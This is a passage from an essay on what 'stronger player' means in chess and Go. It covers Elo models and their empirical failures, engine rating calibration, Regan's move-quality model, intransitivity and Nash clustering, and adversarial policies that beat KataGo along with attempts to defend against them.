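Ratings also predict results between people who have never played each other. If Anna is 200 points above Ben, and Ben is 200 above Carla, then Anna is 400 above Carla. So an observer who has watched Anna score 76% against Ben, and Ben score 76% against Carla, must expect Anna to score 91% against Carla. The odds multiply, so two 200-point gaps, each giving odds of about 3.16 to 1, together give odds of 10 to 1.

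A thousand players form 499,500 pairs. Once we give one player an arbitrary rating, the other 999 ratings fix the expected score for every pair. The model has a great deal of content in Popper's sense, because almost any made-up table of 499,500 scores would contradict it. It also rules out cycles, such as Anna usually beating Ben, Ben usually beating Carla and Carla usually beating Anna.

In the story, Humman complains that there is no little engine with a number on it inside a chess player's head. Tessa answers that Elo ratings don't require one. If one player usually beats a second, and the second usually beats a third, that only has to help you guess how the first will do against the third. She adds that this might not have been true, and that we know it is only from chess players' results.

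Humman's claim to be rated about 2330 can be refuted without his playing another game, because it also implies ratings for his opponents. He scores 75% against Chimzee, so Chimzee would have to be about 2140. Mr Neumann, who kept beating Humman until Humman stopped playing him, would have to be above 2330. If Chimzee went to a tournament and kept losing to players rated 1500, that would be strong evidence that Humman's estimate of himself is too high.

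### Is the model true?

In *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, Tang, Wang and Jin (2025) tested the Bradley–Terry model on eight sets of real results. The two largest contained 12.9 million online games of Go and 11.6 million of chess. Four others covered tennis, Scrabble, the computer game StarCraft and renju, a board game in which players try to get five stones in a row. The last two covered contests between 27 types of deck from the card game Hearthstone, and between 129 AI language models, which competed for the votes of people comparing their answers.

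For most of the sets, they split the games at random into two halves and calculated ratings from the first half. They then fitted new ratings to the second half and checked whether adding the old ones improved the fit. If the rating model were true, the old ratings would add only noise, but they improved the fit. The exceptions were the Hearthstone and language-model data, where this test found nothing wrong but a second test, which looked for patterns that single ratings cannot express, did. The model failed in all eight sets. If it were true, the chance of so large a discrepancy would be below one in 10,000 in seven of them and about one in a thousand for the language models.

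With millions of games, though, a test can detect very small errors. Enough tosses would prove that a coin landing heads 50.1% of the time isn't fair, but 50% would still be a good forecast. So Tang and colleagues also measured how well Elo predicted each game from the games before it. They gave each forecast a penalty based on the probability it had assigned to the actual result. A 50% forecast always receives a penalty of 1 bit, while a confident forecast receives less if it is right and more if it is wrong.

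They compared Elo with two more flexible methods. The first gives each player several numbers instead of one, so it can represent cycles. The second ignores ratings and keeps a separate record for each pair of players. The table shows the average penalties in bits for four of the games. They did not report a figure for separate records in chess.

| Game | Elo | Several numbers per player | Separate record for each pair |
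|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft | 0.824 | 0.841 | 0.974 |
| Tennis | 0.901 | 0.918 | 0.984 |
| Chess | 0.922 | 0.921 | – |
| Hearthstone | 0.995 | 0.988 | 0.989 |

None of these penalties is far below 1, partly because most of the games were between players of similar strength, where even a perfect forecaster would often give a probability close to 50%. Tang and colleagues were surprised that the flexible methods did not do better. The first of these methods narrowly beat Elo in chess and Go, but in both games it lost to TrueSkill, a related system that also rates each player mainly by one number. A simple system of this kind forecast best in seven of the eight sets, although the differences were tiny among the language models.

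They explain this by how few games most people play. The average chess player in their data had played about 125 games, in a pool of 185,000 possible opponents. A method that keeps separate records has no data on two players who have never met, while Elo can compare them using their results against other opponents. With plenty of games, the flexible methods could use their extra detail. Elo came last on Hearthstone, where each deck had about 4,600 games against only 26 rivals. When Tang and colleagues kept only the 480 busiest Go players, the method with several numbers again beat Elo.

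The Elo model is strictly false, but for a typical pair of players it gives about the best forecast anyone has. It can still be badly wrong, as Tang and colleagues showed with an example of five imaginary players, four of whom are enough to show the problem. Ben scores 70% against Dora, Dora scores 51% against Ed, and Carla scores 99% against Ed. Ben never plays Carla or Ed, but he would beat Carla 60% of the time and score 99% against Ed. Dora and Ed are almost level, and Carla beats Ed far more reliably than Ben beats Dora, so Elo rates Carla about 640 points above Ben and predicts that she would score 98% against him. More games between the same pairs would not correct this.

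### Engines that no human can test

Ratings of the best chess programs, known as engines, depend entirely on comparisons through third players. In *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* (2023), Lc0 became the first engine to pass 3600, with a rating of 3610 after 297 games. The highest FIDE rating any human has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2882. Taken at face value, the 728-point gap means Lc0 would score 98.5% against Carlsen at his peak.

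A match between them would show that Lc0 was stronger, but would measure the gap very poorly. With a lead of 700 rating points, the engine would concede about 1.7 points in 100 games, and with a lead of 900, about 0.6. Telling these leads apart at odds of 100 to 1 would take around 800 games. For the same reason, SSDF called matches across gaps of more than 400 rating points meaningless. Handicap games would be closer, but they test a somewhat different skill. So the testers match each engine against others of similar strength, which have played slightly weaker ones, and so on down to programs that humans could still beat.

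Games between engines determine only the differences between their ratings. To put its list on a human scale, SSDF used several hundred tournament games between computers and people. It noted in about 1995 that such games were getting harder to arrange as the programs improved. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, SSDF lowered the scale several times in the 1980s, including by about 70 points in 1989, and by another 100 in 2000 because the top engines' ratings were too high compared with those of humans.

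Shifting every rating on the list by the same amount cannot correct gaps between ratings that are too large. In a forum discussion of the Swedish list, *How Should SSDF Recalibrate*, Tomic (2000) argued that games between programs exaggerate the gaps between them because the programs all have much the same strengths. A program that calculates slightly further than another of the same kind may beat it regularly without doing much better against people. In *CCRL scaling versus human player*, Laskos (2019) gave a rule of thumb for another engine list, multiplying the engine's distance from 2800 by 0.7. An engine rated 2300 on that list would then be about 2450 on the human scale.

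There is some evidence from games that a single rating doesn't transfer accurately from engines to people. Sonas (2003), in *Computers vs computers and humans*, found that the strongest engines scored worse than their ratings predicted against much weaker humans, and better than predicted against grandmasters rated above 2600. The engine Shredder scored 8.5 out of 10 in each of two tournaments in Argentina, but the opposition in one was 120 points weaker on average, so one result suggested a rating of about 2740 and the other about 2620. Sonas concluded that a game against a human was worth two against other computers for judging an engine's strength.

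Lc0's rating of 3610 could therefore be wrong by hundreds of points as a prediction of its results against humans. If Laskos's rule also held above 2800, which he did not claim, the rating would fall to about 3370. Lc0 would still be nearly 500 points above Carlsen's best rating and would score about 94% against him.

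## What does the belief predict about single moves?

In his 2008 puzzle, Yudkowsky guessed the same move for Kasparov as for Mr G in every position. He could still have expected their actual moves to differ. If Kasparov is better, a strong chess program that checks both men's games afterwards should find fewer and smaller mistakes in Kasparov's. Yudkowsky could bet on this without knowing where any of the mistakes would be. The belief that Kasparov is better should also affect how Yudkowsky reacts when he thinks he has spotted a mistake.

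### When you think you see a better move

If you think you see a better move than Deep Blue's, you are probably wrong, because Deep Blue is efficient relative to you, which means you can't predictably improve on its choices. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* applies this idea to any agent within some domain, and advises ordinary chess players to regard modern chess programs this way.

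An efficient agent can still make mistakes. Arbital compares it to the stock market, where prices often turn out to have been wrong but hardly anyone can tell beforehand in which direction. Likewise, you may be right that a chess program's move is a mistake, but you can't tell which of your objections are correct. One test would be to let you overrule the program whenever you feel sure that it is blundering. If it is efficient relative to you, you should expect it to do no better with your help, and probably worse.

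Efficiency also rules out some explanations of an agent's moves. Yudkowsky (2016) recalls in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* that people used to say one early chess program moved its queen too much, or another didn't understand the centre. Anyone who knew of such a weakness could have improved the program's play by correcting for it. According to Arbital's *Time-machine metaphor for efficient agents*, people without a computer can no longer find systematic differences between a modern engine's moves and the moves that lead to a win.

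An agent can be stronger than you without being efficient relative to you. A chess player rated 200 points above you will sometimes leave a piece where you can take it, and it would be silly to assume a trap every time. One Arbital reader thought that when directions from Google Maps seem stupid, there is about a 40% chance that they really are.

It is less clear whether the best human players should defer to chess programs as completely as other people should. Arbital makes an exception for grandmasters with hours to think, and says that programs are not yet so good that every apparent mistake must actually be a good move. Yudkowsky went further in 2016 and dismissed the idea that even the smartest human could spot a flaw in an engine's play unaided.

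### AlphaGo's mistakes

He was writing about the March 2016 match between AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go, and Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. He wrote most of the post after AlphaGo had won the second game, and published it while AlphaGo was winning the third. Professionals commenting on the first two games thought that AlphaGo was making mistakes. Positions seemed to them to favour Lee, and then they thought that the game had turned against him.

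Yudkowsky suspected that Lee's chances had been shrinking steadily, without a turning point, while the professionals misread the board. AlphaGo chose moves to make a win as likely as possible, whatever the margin, so half a point was enough. A move that gives up some territory to make a narrow win safer looks like an error to someone counting territory. He argued that people should distrust their objections to AlphaGo's moves, just as they should with a modern chess engine's.

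Then AlphaGo lost the fourth game. Yudkowsky added a note saying that the loss had at least partly invalidated his post, and that AlphaGo was probably "superhuman with bugs". By this he meant that most of its stupid-looking moves were too clever for people to understand, but a few were actually stupid. He also wondered whether the games had looked even because of a quirk in AlphaGo's search method that was unrelated to its strength.

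AlphaGo won the match 4–1, which supported the belief that it was stronger than Lee, but the match undermined Yudkowsky's claim that it was efficient relative to the professionals. After the fourth game, a professional who thought he saw AlphaGo make a mistake still had reason to doubt himself, but less than that claim implied.

The three wins didn't show that the disputed moves in those games were good, since a stronger player can win despite several mistakes. Someone has to judge the moves separately from the result. Yudkowsky expected Go programs to become good enough to do this within a few years, as chess programs already were.

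### Measuring the quality of a move

A chess engine gives each legal move a value in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. If the best move is worth +50 and a player chooses one worth +20, she has lost 30 centipawns. Her average centipawn loss is the average of these losses over all her moves.

Ismail (2022), in *Human and Machine Intelligence in n-Person Games with Partial Knowledge*, points out two weaknesses of this measure. Losing 30 centipawns can matter a great deal in a level position but hardly matters to someone who is already winning easily. Engines also calculate their values as if an engine would play both sides for the rest of the game.

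Counting how often a player chooses the engine's top-ranked move also has problems, because a match means little when the move was forced or several moves were equally good. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist and International Master, began working on this after the 2006 world championship match, when Veselin Topalov's manager accused Vladimir Kramnik of getting help from a computer. In *Scoping the Mind With Turing's Chess Machine*, Regan (2012) describes checking the accusation. In one game, Kramnik had matched the engine Fritz on 29 of his last 32 moves. But 21 of the 32 moves were forced, and in five other positions several moves were equally good. Two of the remaining six moves were clear mistakes.

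Regan concluded that a match means little when one move stands out, and much more when several are nearly as good. Regan and Haworth (2011), in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, turned this into a model that gives the probability of each legal move. They start from the gap δᵢ between the engine's value for the best move and its value for move *i*, measured in pawns and scaled down when one side is far ahead. They then calculate:

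yᵢ = e^(−(δᵢ/s)^c)

pᵢ = p₀^(1/yᵢ)

Here p₀ is the probability of the best move and is set so that all the probabilities add up to 1. The best move has a gap of zero, so its *y* is 1. A worse move has a smaller *y*, which raises p₀ to a higher power and so makes the move less likely.

In Regan and Haworth's model, a player's rating affects the predictions through two parameters, sensitivity (*s*) and consistency (*c*). A player with a low *s* notices small differences in value, and a player with a high *c* makes fewer big mistakes.

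Suppose there are only three legal moves, with gaps of 0, 0.1 and 0.5. (In a level position, these last two correspond to losing about a tenth of a pawn and two thirds of a pawn.) With Regan and Haworth's values of *s* and *c* for two ratings, the model gives these probabilities:

| Move | Player rated 2700 | Player rated 1600 |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 68% | 60% |
| Slightly worse | 31% | 32% |
| Much worse | 0.7% | 8% |

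An observer who has no idea how the three moves rank would have to give each a probability of one third, whoever was playing. But he can still predict that the grandmaster is about a tenth as likely as the club player to choose the worst one. Yudkowsky was in this position with Kasparov and Mr G, although the difference between two grandmasters would be far smaller.

### What the games show

Regan and Haworth found their values of *s* and *c* by having Rybka 3, a leading engine of the time, analyse more than 6,000 tournament games in which both players had nearly the same rating. They left out the first eight moves of each game and positions in which one side was more than three pawns ahead. The table gives six of their twelve groups for 2006 to 2009.

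| Rating | *s* | *c* | Chose Rybka's favourite move | Average error (scaled pawns) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2700 | 0.080 | 0.513 | 56.3% | 0.056 |
| 2400 | 0.100 | 0.492 | 51.8% | 0.074 |
| 2200 | 0.120 | 0.478 | 48.3% | 0.092 |
| 2000 | 0.143 | 0.464 | 46.1% | 0.115 |
| 1800 | 0.149 | 0.450 | 45.4% | 0.122 |
| 1600 | 0.168 | 0.436 | 42.9% | 0.137 |

Higher-rated players made smaller errors, except that the 1800 group did slightly better than the 1900 group. Players rated 2600 made almost the same average error in the late 1970s and early 1990s as in the 2000s. These patterns were not guaranteed, because ratings come only from game results, and Rybka evaluated the moves without using those results.

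The elite players chose Rybka's favourite move only 13 percentage points more often than the club players did, but their average error was less than half as large. They gain much of their advantage by avoiding bad moves. An observer who knew only how often a player matched Rybka would need an average of about 130 moves, or roughly four games, to reach odds of 100 to 1 that the player was rated 2700 rather than 1600.

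The model can also find the rating that best fits a set of moves. Regan tried this on a player's games at the 2010 Chess Olympiad, after an accomplice had confessed to cheating on most of the moves in four of them. Those moves best fit a rating of 3240, and the player's other five games a rating of 2547. This is a good test because the confession identified the suspicious games independently of the model. The number of matches with the engine was much weaker evidence. The model predicted that 60% of those moves would match, and 72% did, a difference Regan called barely significant.

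A rating based on moves can be very imprecise when there are only a few games. Regan (2026), in *Chess Research and Public Interests*, applies a newer version of the model to a 1979 tournament in Montreal, where Anatoly Karpov and Mikhail Tal shared first place with 12 points out of 18. Karpov's moves fit a rating of 2625, give or take 155 points, and Tal's fit 2730, give or take 185. These ranges overlap too much to show which of them played better. Karpov had the better *s* and Tal the better *c*, so they seem to have been good in different ways.

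The engine used as the judge also has to be strong enough, and slides for *Intrinsic Chess Ratings* recommend one rated 200 to 400 points above the players. But Regan and Haworth estimated that Rybka, at the search depth they used, would play at 2650 to 2700, about the same level as their strongest group. Judged by itself, Rybka would make no errors. A straight line through the errors of the six strongest groups reaches zero at a rating of about 3450, so this method would have overrated Rybka by more than 700 points. Ismail met a similar problem when judging games between engines. The best engines had negative losses, meaning that the judge's evaluation of their positions rose after their moves. He took this as a sign that they were stronger than the judge.

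### Are strong players' moves unpredictable?

The argument about Deep Blue showed that a weaker player cannot predict all of a stronger player's moves, but it did not establish how many he would miss. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) puts the average number of legal moves at over 30, so random guesses would be right about 3% of the time. Programs trained on human games do far better. In 2020, McIlroy-Young and colleagues introduced Maia, a set of neural networks, each trained to predict the moves of players in one rating range. Its successor, Maia-2, used a single network for all ratings.

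*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced Maia-3 and compared it with earlier programs on 884,049 positions from fast online games, leaving out opening moves and moves made in a rush. The original Maia predicted 51.6% of the moves correctly, Maia-2 52.0% and Maia-3 57.1%. *Matilda* (2026) calls Maia-3 the most accurate predictor of human moves so far.

With the right program, we can foresee more than half of the moves that people make, so the premise that we can't foresee a good player's moves needs qualifying. But many of these moves are forced or obvious, like most of Kramnik's, and predicting several in a row is much harder. If each prediction independently has a 57% chance of being right, the chance of predicting a player's next ten moves is about one in 270.

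It is harder to say whether strong players are less predictable than weak ones. *Predicting Human Chess Moves* (2025) divides players into seven groups by skill and predicts their moves from common sequences of earlier moves. The weakest and strongest groups were the hardest to predict, apparently because they often departed from the patterns the models had learned. In Regan and Haworth's data, by contrast, always guessing Rybka's top-ranked move worked best for the strongest players.

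These results are compatible because the predictors rely on different knowledge. A model that has learned common sequences predicts poorly when a player leaves them, whether from ignorance or because she has found something better. Rybka is best at predicting players who can find the moves it finds. This fits Vingean uncertainty, in which unpredictability depends on how much the observer knows compared with the agent. Neither result measures how well a beginner without a computer would predict moves, which was the case in Yudkowsky's puzzle.

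Players also have habits. *Matilda* cites earlier work in which further training on one person's games improved Maia's predictions for that person by 4 to 5 percentage points, although this required at least 5,000 games. A fan who knew which openings Kasparov and Mr G each liked might therefore make different forecasts for them. But those forecasts would come from knowing the players' styles, and the fan couldn't use them to work out who was stronger.

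### Is there such a thing as a better move?

All this assumes that some moves are better than others. In Yudkowsky's story about the club player Mr Humman, Tessa makes the same assumption when she explains why Elo ratings work. She imagines comparing the moves Humman and Mr Neumann would probably make in each position, and drawing an arrow to show whose is better and by how much. Perhaps 90% of the arrows point towards Neumann. Humman may be better in a few kinds of position, but Neumann's many small advantages add up to a higher rating.

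A reader of the story replied that this begs the question. Humman could say that no move is good in itself, because a knight move that works against a cautious player might fail against an aggressive one. If so, we couldn't draw any arrows until we knew the opponent. The reader thought Tessa was right about ratings but had left out the premise that chess has a strategy no opponent can exploit, because it is a finite game in which one side's gain is the other's loss.

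A theorem associated with Ernst Zermelo, who published on the subject in 1913, implies that with perfect play, every chess position is a win for White, a win for Black or a draw. We can see why by working backwards from the positions in which the game is over. A position is won for the player to move if at least one of her moves leads to a position lost for her opponent. It is lost if all her moves lead to positions won for her opponent, and otherwise it is drawn. Because the rules don't allow a game to go on forever, this procedure eventually labels every position.

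We can grade a move by whether it keeps the result that perfect play would give or worsens it, for example by turning a win into a draw. This grade doesn't depend on the opponent, so a move can be good or bad without reference to a particular one.

But Tessa needs more than this. Nobody can work out the grades except in endings with few pieces. They are also too coarse, because in a drawn position a move that sets the opponent a hard problem gets the same grade as one that lets him draw easily. A strategy that no one can exploit guarantees only the result of perfect play, which may well be a draw from the starting position, so that guarantee doesn't explain why Neumann keeps beating Humman.

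apriiori's *as if chess moves could ever have an objective quality*, a blog post from November 2025, adds that a theoretically losing move can be the better choice. Suppose Humman can win by force, but only if he sacrifices his queen and then finds ten exact moves in a row. If he has a 90% chance of finding each one, he will win 35% of the time, and let's say that he loses otherwise. He could instead play a move that loses to a reply so obscure that his opponent has only a 20% chance of finding it, and wins if the opponent misses it. The losing move gives him an 80% chance, so he should play it.

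A master in Humman's place, with a 99% chance of finding each exact move, would win 90% of the time with the sacrifice, so she should play it. Humman should try the sacrifice too if his opponent is strong enough to find the obscure reply nine times out of ten, because the losing move would then give him only a 10% chance. Under Zermelo's theorem, each move has the same grade in all three cases, but which move gives the better chance depends on both players. Regan's remark that the best move in chess is the same for all human players, while in sports it may depend on natural talent, is therefore true only of the theoretical grade.

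apriiori has more ordinary examples too. Engines sometimes disagree about a move, and may change their assessment if they are given longer to think. Elite players prepare for particular opponents, and may choose an opening that costs them 30 centipawns because they expect the opponent not to know it. Someone who is good at complicated positions may give up half a pawn in a fast game to reach one. Tessa's comparison also puts both players in the same position, but Neumann doesn't need to play Humman's favourite opening well. He only needs to play well against it.

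These are good objections to Tessa's explanation, but they are weaker against the prediction about moves. Rybka's evaluations did not depend on who was playing, yet they still followed the ratings closely from 1600 to 2700. That would be hard to explain if the best move usually depended heavily on the opponent. apriiori accepts that engine evaluations work most of the time, and guesses that a losing move is better than a winning one only in exceptional cases, at least in high-level play.

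The objections matter more when the players are close in strength. Ismail compared leading grandmasters by how many points per game their mistakes would be expected to lose them. The figure was 0.75 for Bobby Fischer and 0.66 for Magnus Carlsen, so Carlsen's moves were more accurate. Yet they tied on Ismail's overall score, which also includes game results. Ismail suggests that Fischer's moves provoked more errors from his opponents. But he didn't adjust these scores for opponents' strength, so Fischer's opponents may just have been weaker than Carlsen's.

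## Does "stronger" put agents in a single order?

If a player's results depend partly on who the opponent is, it may be impossible to rank players from best to worst. Anna might usually beat Ben, Ben usually beat Carla, and Carla usually beat Anna. Game theorists call this intransitivity, and the simplest example is rock-paper-scissors.

Suppose the three players score as follows:

| | Against Anna | Against Ben | Against Carla | Average |
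|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | – | 70% | 30% | 50% |
| Ben | 30% | – | 70% | 50% |
| Carla | 70% | 30% | – | 50% |

No set of Elo ratings can reproduce this table. The formula gives a score above 50% only to the higher-rated player, so Anna's rating would have to be above Ben's, Ben's above Carla's, and Carla's above Anna's. A 70% score corresponds to a lead of 147 points, so the three leads together would put Anna's rating 441 points above itself, which is impossible.

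If all the pairs play equally often, the best-fitting ratings are the same for all three players and give a 50% forecast for every game. The belief that Anna is stronger than Ben still gives a good forecast for games between those two, but it doesn't help predict how either of them will do against Carla.

Ratings can also give wrong forecasts when there is no cycle. If Anna leads Ben by 200 points and Ben leads Carla by 200, Elo forecasts that Anna will score 91% against Carla. If she scores only 80%, the forecast is wrong even though the order of the players is clear.

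### Ratings depend on who plays whom

In cases like these, a player's rating depends on the match schedule as well as on how well everyone plays. *Elo Ratings in the Presense of Intransitivity* (Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan, 2024) proves this using schedules in which some pairs never meet.

Suppose Anna and Carla never play each other. Anna's results against Ben put her 147 points above him, and Ben's results against Carla put him 147 points above her. Anna therefore comes top, 294 points above Carla, although Carla would win 70% of their games. Leaving out a different pair puts a different player on top:

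| Pair that never meets | Top | Middle | Bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna and Carla | Anna | Ben | Carla |
| Anna and Ben | Ben | Carla | Anna |
| Ben and Carla | Carla | Anna | Ben |

Under each schedule, the ratings perfectly fit the pairings that take place, so an observer would see no sign of a problem in the results.

The general proof works the same way. Each player is a dot, and a line joins every two players who meet. Each line is labelled with the rating gap that matches the two players' true chances against each other. If the lines connect everyone without forming a loop, there is only one route between any two players, and the gaps along it add up to the difference between their final ratings. When single ratings can describe everyone's chances, every possible route between two players gives the same total. When they can't, some two players have two possible routes between them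 with different totals. One schedule can include the first route and another the second, so the two schedules will produce different ratings.

Hamilton and colleagues also prove that, leaving out draws, if the schedule stays fixed and connects all the players, there is exactly one set of ratings at which nobody's rating is expected to change. The ratings will tend to stay near those values, though a different schedule would have led to different ones. But many tournaments and websites match players with similar ratings, so the schedule changes as the ratings do, and the ratings may never settle.

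A player's mix of opponents distorts their rating only to the extent that the rating model fails. Elo forecasts games between typical chess players about as well as any known method, so most of their ratings probably aren't distorted much. The distortion can be large for a player with an unusual set of opponents.

### A strategy that nobody can exploit

A game can have a best way to play even when there is a cycle among its players. In 1928 the mathematician John von Neumann proved the minimax theorem for finite two-player zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is always the other's loss. Every such game has a value. One player has a strategy that earns at least this value on average, whatever the opponent does, and the opponent has a strategy that prevents her from averaging more.

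The strategy may involve choosing at random. Suppose two captains each secretly pick Anna, Ben or Carla to play for them, and each captain scores 50% if they pick the same player. A captain who always picks Anna will score only 30% once the other captain starts picking Carla. But a captain who picks at random, choosing each player a third of the time, will average (50% + 70% + 30%) / 3 = 50%, whoever the other captain picks. Any other mixture would let the other captain average more than 50%.

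In chess and Go, where both players can see the whole board, perfect play doesn't require randomness. But nobody can play either game perfectly, and the theorem doesn't rank imperfect players. It also doesn't imply that an unexploitable player will score the most. Against a captain who always picks Anna, the captain who picks at random averages 50%, while one who notices the pattern can pick Carla every time and score 70%.

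Ranking imperfect players by exploitability doesn't separate them very well. A player's exploitability is how far above the value of the game the best possible opponent would score against it. If a chess program always plays the same move in the same position, anyone who can beat it once can beat it every time by repeating the same moves. A superb program with a single losing line would therefore be just as exploitable as a terrible one. The measure becomes more useful if we limit how much effort the opponent can spend looking for weaknesses.

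### How common are cycles?

*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proposes that the games people enjoy share a common shape, that of a spinning top. Height stands for skill, and width stands for how many strategies at that level beat one another in cycles. There are few ways to play almost perfectly, so the shape is narrow at the top, and results there depend mostly on skill. It is also narrow at the bottom, because there are few ways to lose to nearly everyone. The middle is wide because many styles of play are about equally good on average but do well against some styles and badly against others.

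The first proof shows that an enormous number of cycles must exist. Suppose each strategy has a number, which it encodes in its opening moves. Once both sides know each other's number, they look up in a table which of them should win, and play moves that produce that result. If they can exchange numbers before either result becomes impossible, the table can contain any pattern of wins and losses. Noughts and crosses has room for 47 such strategies, and Go has room for a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies.

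Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge that nobody who wanted to win would play like this. But the proof shows that the rules of these games do not guarantee a single order. If there is one, it comes from which kinds of players take part.

To look for cycles among more ordinary strategies, they introduced a method called Nash clustering. It starts with a table of how every strategy scores against every other. The strategies used in the unexploitable mixture for this table form the first cluster. The method then removes them and repeats the process on the rest until none are left. Anna, Ben and Carla would form one cluster of three. If Dora loses to all of them, she would be in a second cluster by herself. Without cycles or ties, every cluster has one member, so large clusters are a sign of intransitivity.

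Czarnecki and colleagues tested nine games. Eight were small enough for simple search programs to play: noughts and crosses, a version in which making a line loses, Connect Four, Hex on a 3×3 board, and Go and Quoridor on 3×3 and 4×4 boards. For each, they created about 1,000 players by varying how far the programs searched and how they made random choices, and they included some that tried to lose. The ninth was StarCraft II, for which they used 900 players from the training of AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the game. In all nine games, the clusters were largest at middle levels of skill.

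The experiments did not include chess or full-sized Go. Adding random noise to results generated from Elo ratings, which contain no cycles, also made the clusters much larger, so a large cluster may only reflect noise.

### Evidence from human games

A year later, in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021) looked for the same shape in games between people. They used records from the websites Lichess (2013 to 2020) and Free Internet Chess Server (2019). They describe the data as over a billion games, but sampled only 120,000 Lichess games a month, or about 11.5 million over eight years.

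Sanjaya and colleagues divided players into narrow rating bands and calculated how each band scored against every other, averaging over the two colours. They then found the Nash clusters and counted the cycles of three bands. Cluster size and the number of cycles both peaked at ratings between 1300 and 1700, in every year and on both sites. The largest clusters contained roughly 50 bands. Most players were also rated in this range, and the researchers suggest that people get stuck there because they have to learn to deal with so many different styles.

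This evidence is weaker than it sounds. The cycles are between rating bands, each an average over many players, so they don't show that any three people beat one another in a circle. Neighbouring bands should also score very close to 50% against each other, so the lower band will often come out ahead by chance. The noise experiment by Czarnecki and colleagues shows that such reversals can enlarge clusters.

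Where two bands had no games against each other, Sanjaya and colleagues filled the gap with Elo's forecast. These forecasts cannot form a cycle by themselves. Gaps are most likely at very high and very low ratings, where there are fewer players, so this method may have created part of the peak in the middle.

*JiangJun* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to just over 10,000 games of Xiangqi, or Chinese chess, from the website PlayOK, and again found the largest clusters at middling ratings. Noise and missing pairings are probably worse here because there are so few games to fill a table of rating bands.

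They also reported a cycle among three versions of a program that had learned by playing against itself. The black version beat red with a probability of 62%, red beat blue with 54%, and blue beat black with 63%. (Their text names the wrong pair for the last figure.) Each pair played at least 100 games. A score of 54 out of 100 could easily be luck, since an equal player would do that well about a quarter of the time. But even if red and blue were equally strong, single ratings couldn't explain why red lost to black and blue beat it. The result would be less impressive if these three were chosen from many versions because they were the most striking.

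### A weak player that beats KataGo

The players in these studies were mostly trying to play well against anyone. A program trained to beat one particular opponent can be very different.

KataGo is a Go program that learned mainly by playing against itself, and it is far stronger than any human in ordinary games. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained another program, the adversary, to beat it. The adversary played against fixed copies of KataGo and learned only from its own side of the games. When choosing a move, it could run KataGo's neural network on any position to help predict the reply, but it could not inspect the network's internal numbers. It started against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win.

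Wang and colleagues' first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, which means choosing moves without looking ahead. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which lost the game under the scoring rules they used. They then stopped KataGo from passing early and trained a new adversary.

The new adversary found a weakness in KataGo's play itself. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring.

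Go programmers measure search in "visits", roughly the number of positions a program considers before each move. With 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players, but the adversary beat it in 97.3% of 1,000 games. With ten million visits, which would take over an hour per move on an expensive home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

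The adversary beats KataGo, but human amateurs easily beat the adversary and have no chance against KataGo in an ordinary game, so the three form a cycle. The adversary's Elo rating would therefore depend on which opponents it played. If it played only KataGo, it would be rated more than 600 points above one of the strongest Go players in the world, but if it played only amateurs, it would be rated below them.

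Wang and colleagues present this as evidence against the spinning-top hypothesis, which implies that cycles become rare among very strong players. The two findings are easier to reconcile than that suggests. The adversary loses to most opponents, so it isn't a strong player by its average results. Nash clustering also allows a strategy in a low cluster to beat one in a high cluster, because it orders only the clusters as wholes. The adversary came from a deliberate search, and a sample of ordinary programs would be very unlikely to include a player like it. But the adversary does show that a very strong player can be vulnerable to a much weaker one.

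Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the adversary's method by studying its games. Without a computer's help, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public Go server. He also won after giving it nine handicap stones, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. Other people have used the method to beat several other top Go programs.

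The attack also affects when an observer should defer to KataGo. A novice can learn to recognise the ring and defend it, so in these positions she can predictably find better moves than KataGo does. KataGo is not efficient relative to her there, although it would easily beat her in a normal game.

### Trying to repair the weakness

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started a small fraction of its practice games from positions in which the attack was under way. By May 2023, KataGo was beating the original adversary in 94.1% of 2,000 games even without search, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website. But after more training, the adversary won 47% of its games against the same network using 4,096 visits of search.

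Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence further and tried two others. One was to alternate between training an attacker and training KataGo against it, for nine rounds. The other was to replace KataGo's type of neural network, which processes the board through small local patches, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board more directly. The table shows how attackers trained against each version did:

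| Version attacked | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All four results come from variations on the ring attack. People found the variations about equally easy to handle, but a program that had learned to stop one often failed against another. The defences still made attacks harder. With 65,536 visits, the December 2023 network lost only 27% of its games to the same attacker, according to *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI. Another new attacker beat the nine-round version in 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096.

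Tseng and colleagues conclude that it is easy to defend against a fixed attack, but not against an opponent who can look for a new one. The vision transformer had the same weakness, so they suspect that it comes from learning through self-play. A program that plays only copies of itself gets little practice against styles it would never use.

Training against a more varied set of opponents might help. Li and colleagues trained their Xiangqi program, JiangJun, against a changing population of earlier versions. An opponent trained to beat it won 8.4% of the time, compared with 25.5% against a program trained by ordinary self-play. A better-trained opponent might still find weaknesses that this one missed. Weaknesses may also become easier to find. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that doesn't require training an adversary before searching for situations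 in which a program plays badly.

### Go programs in 2026

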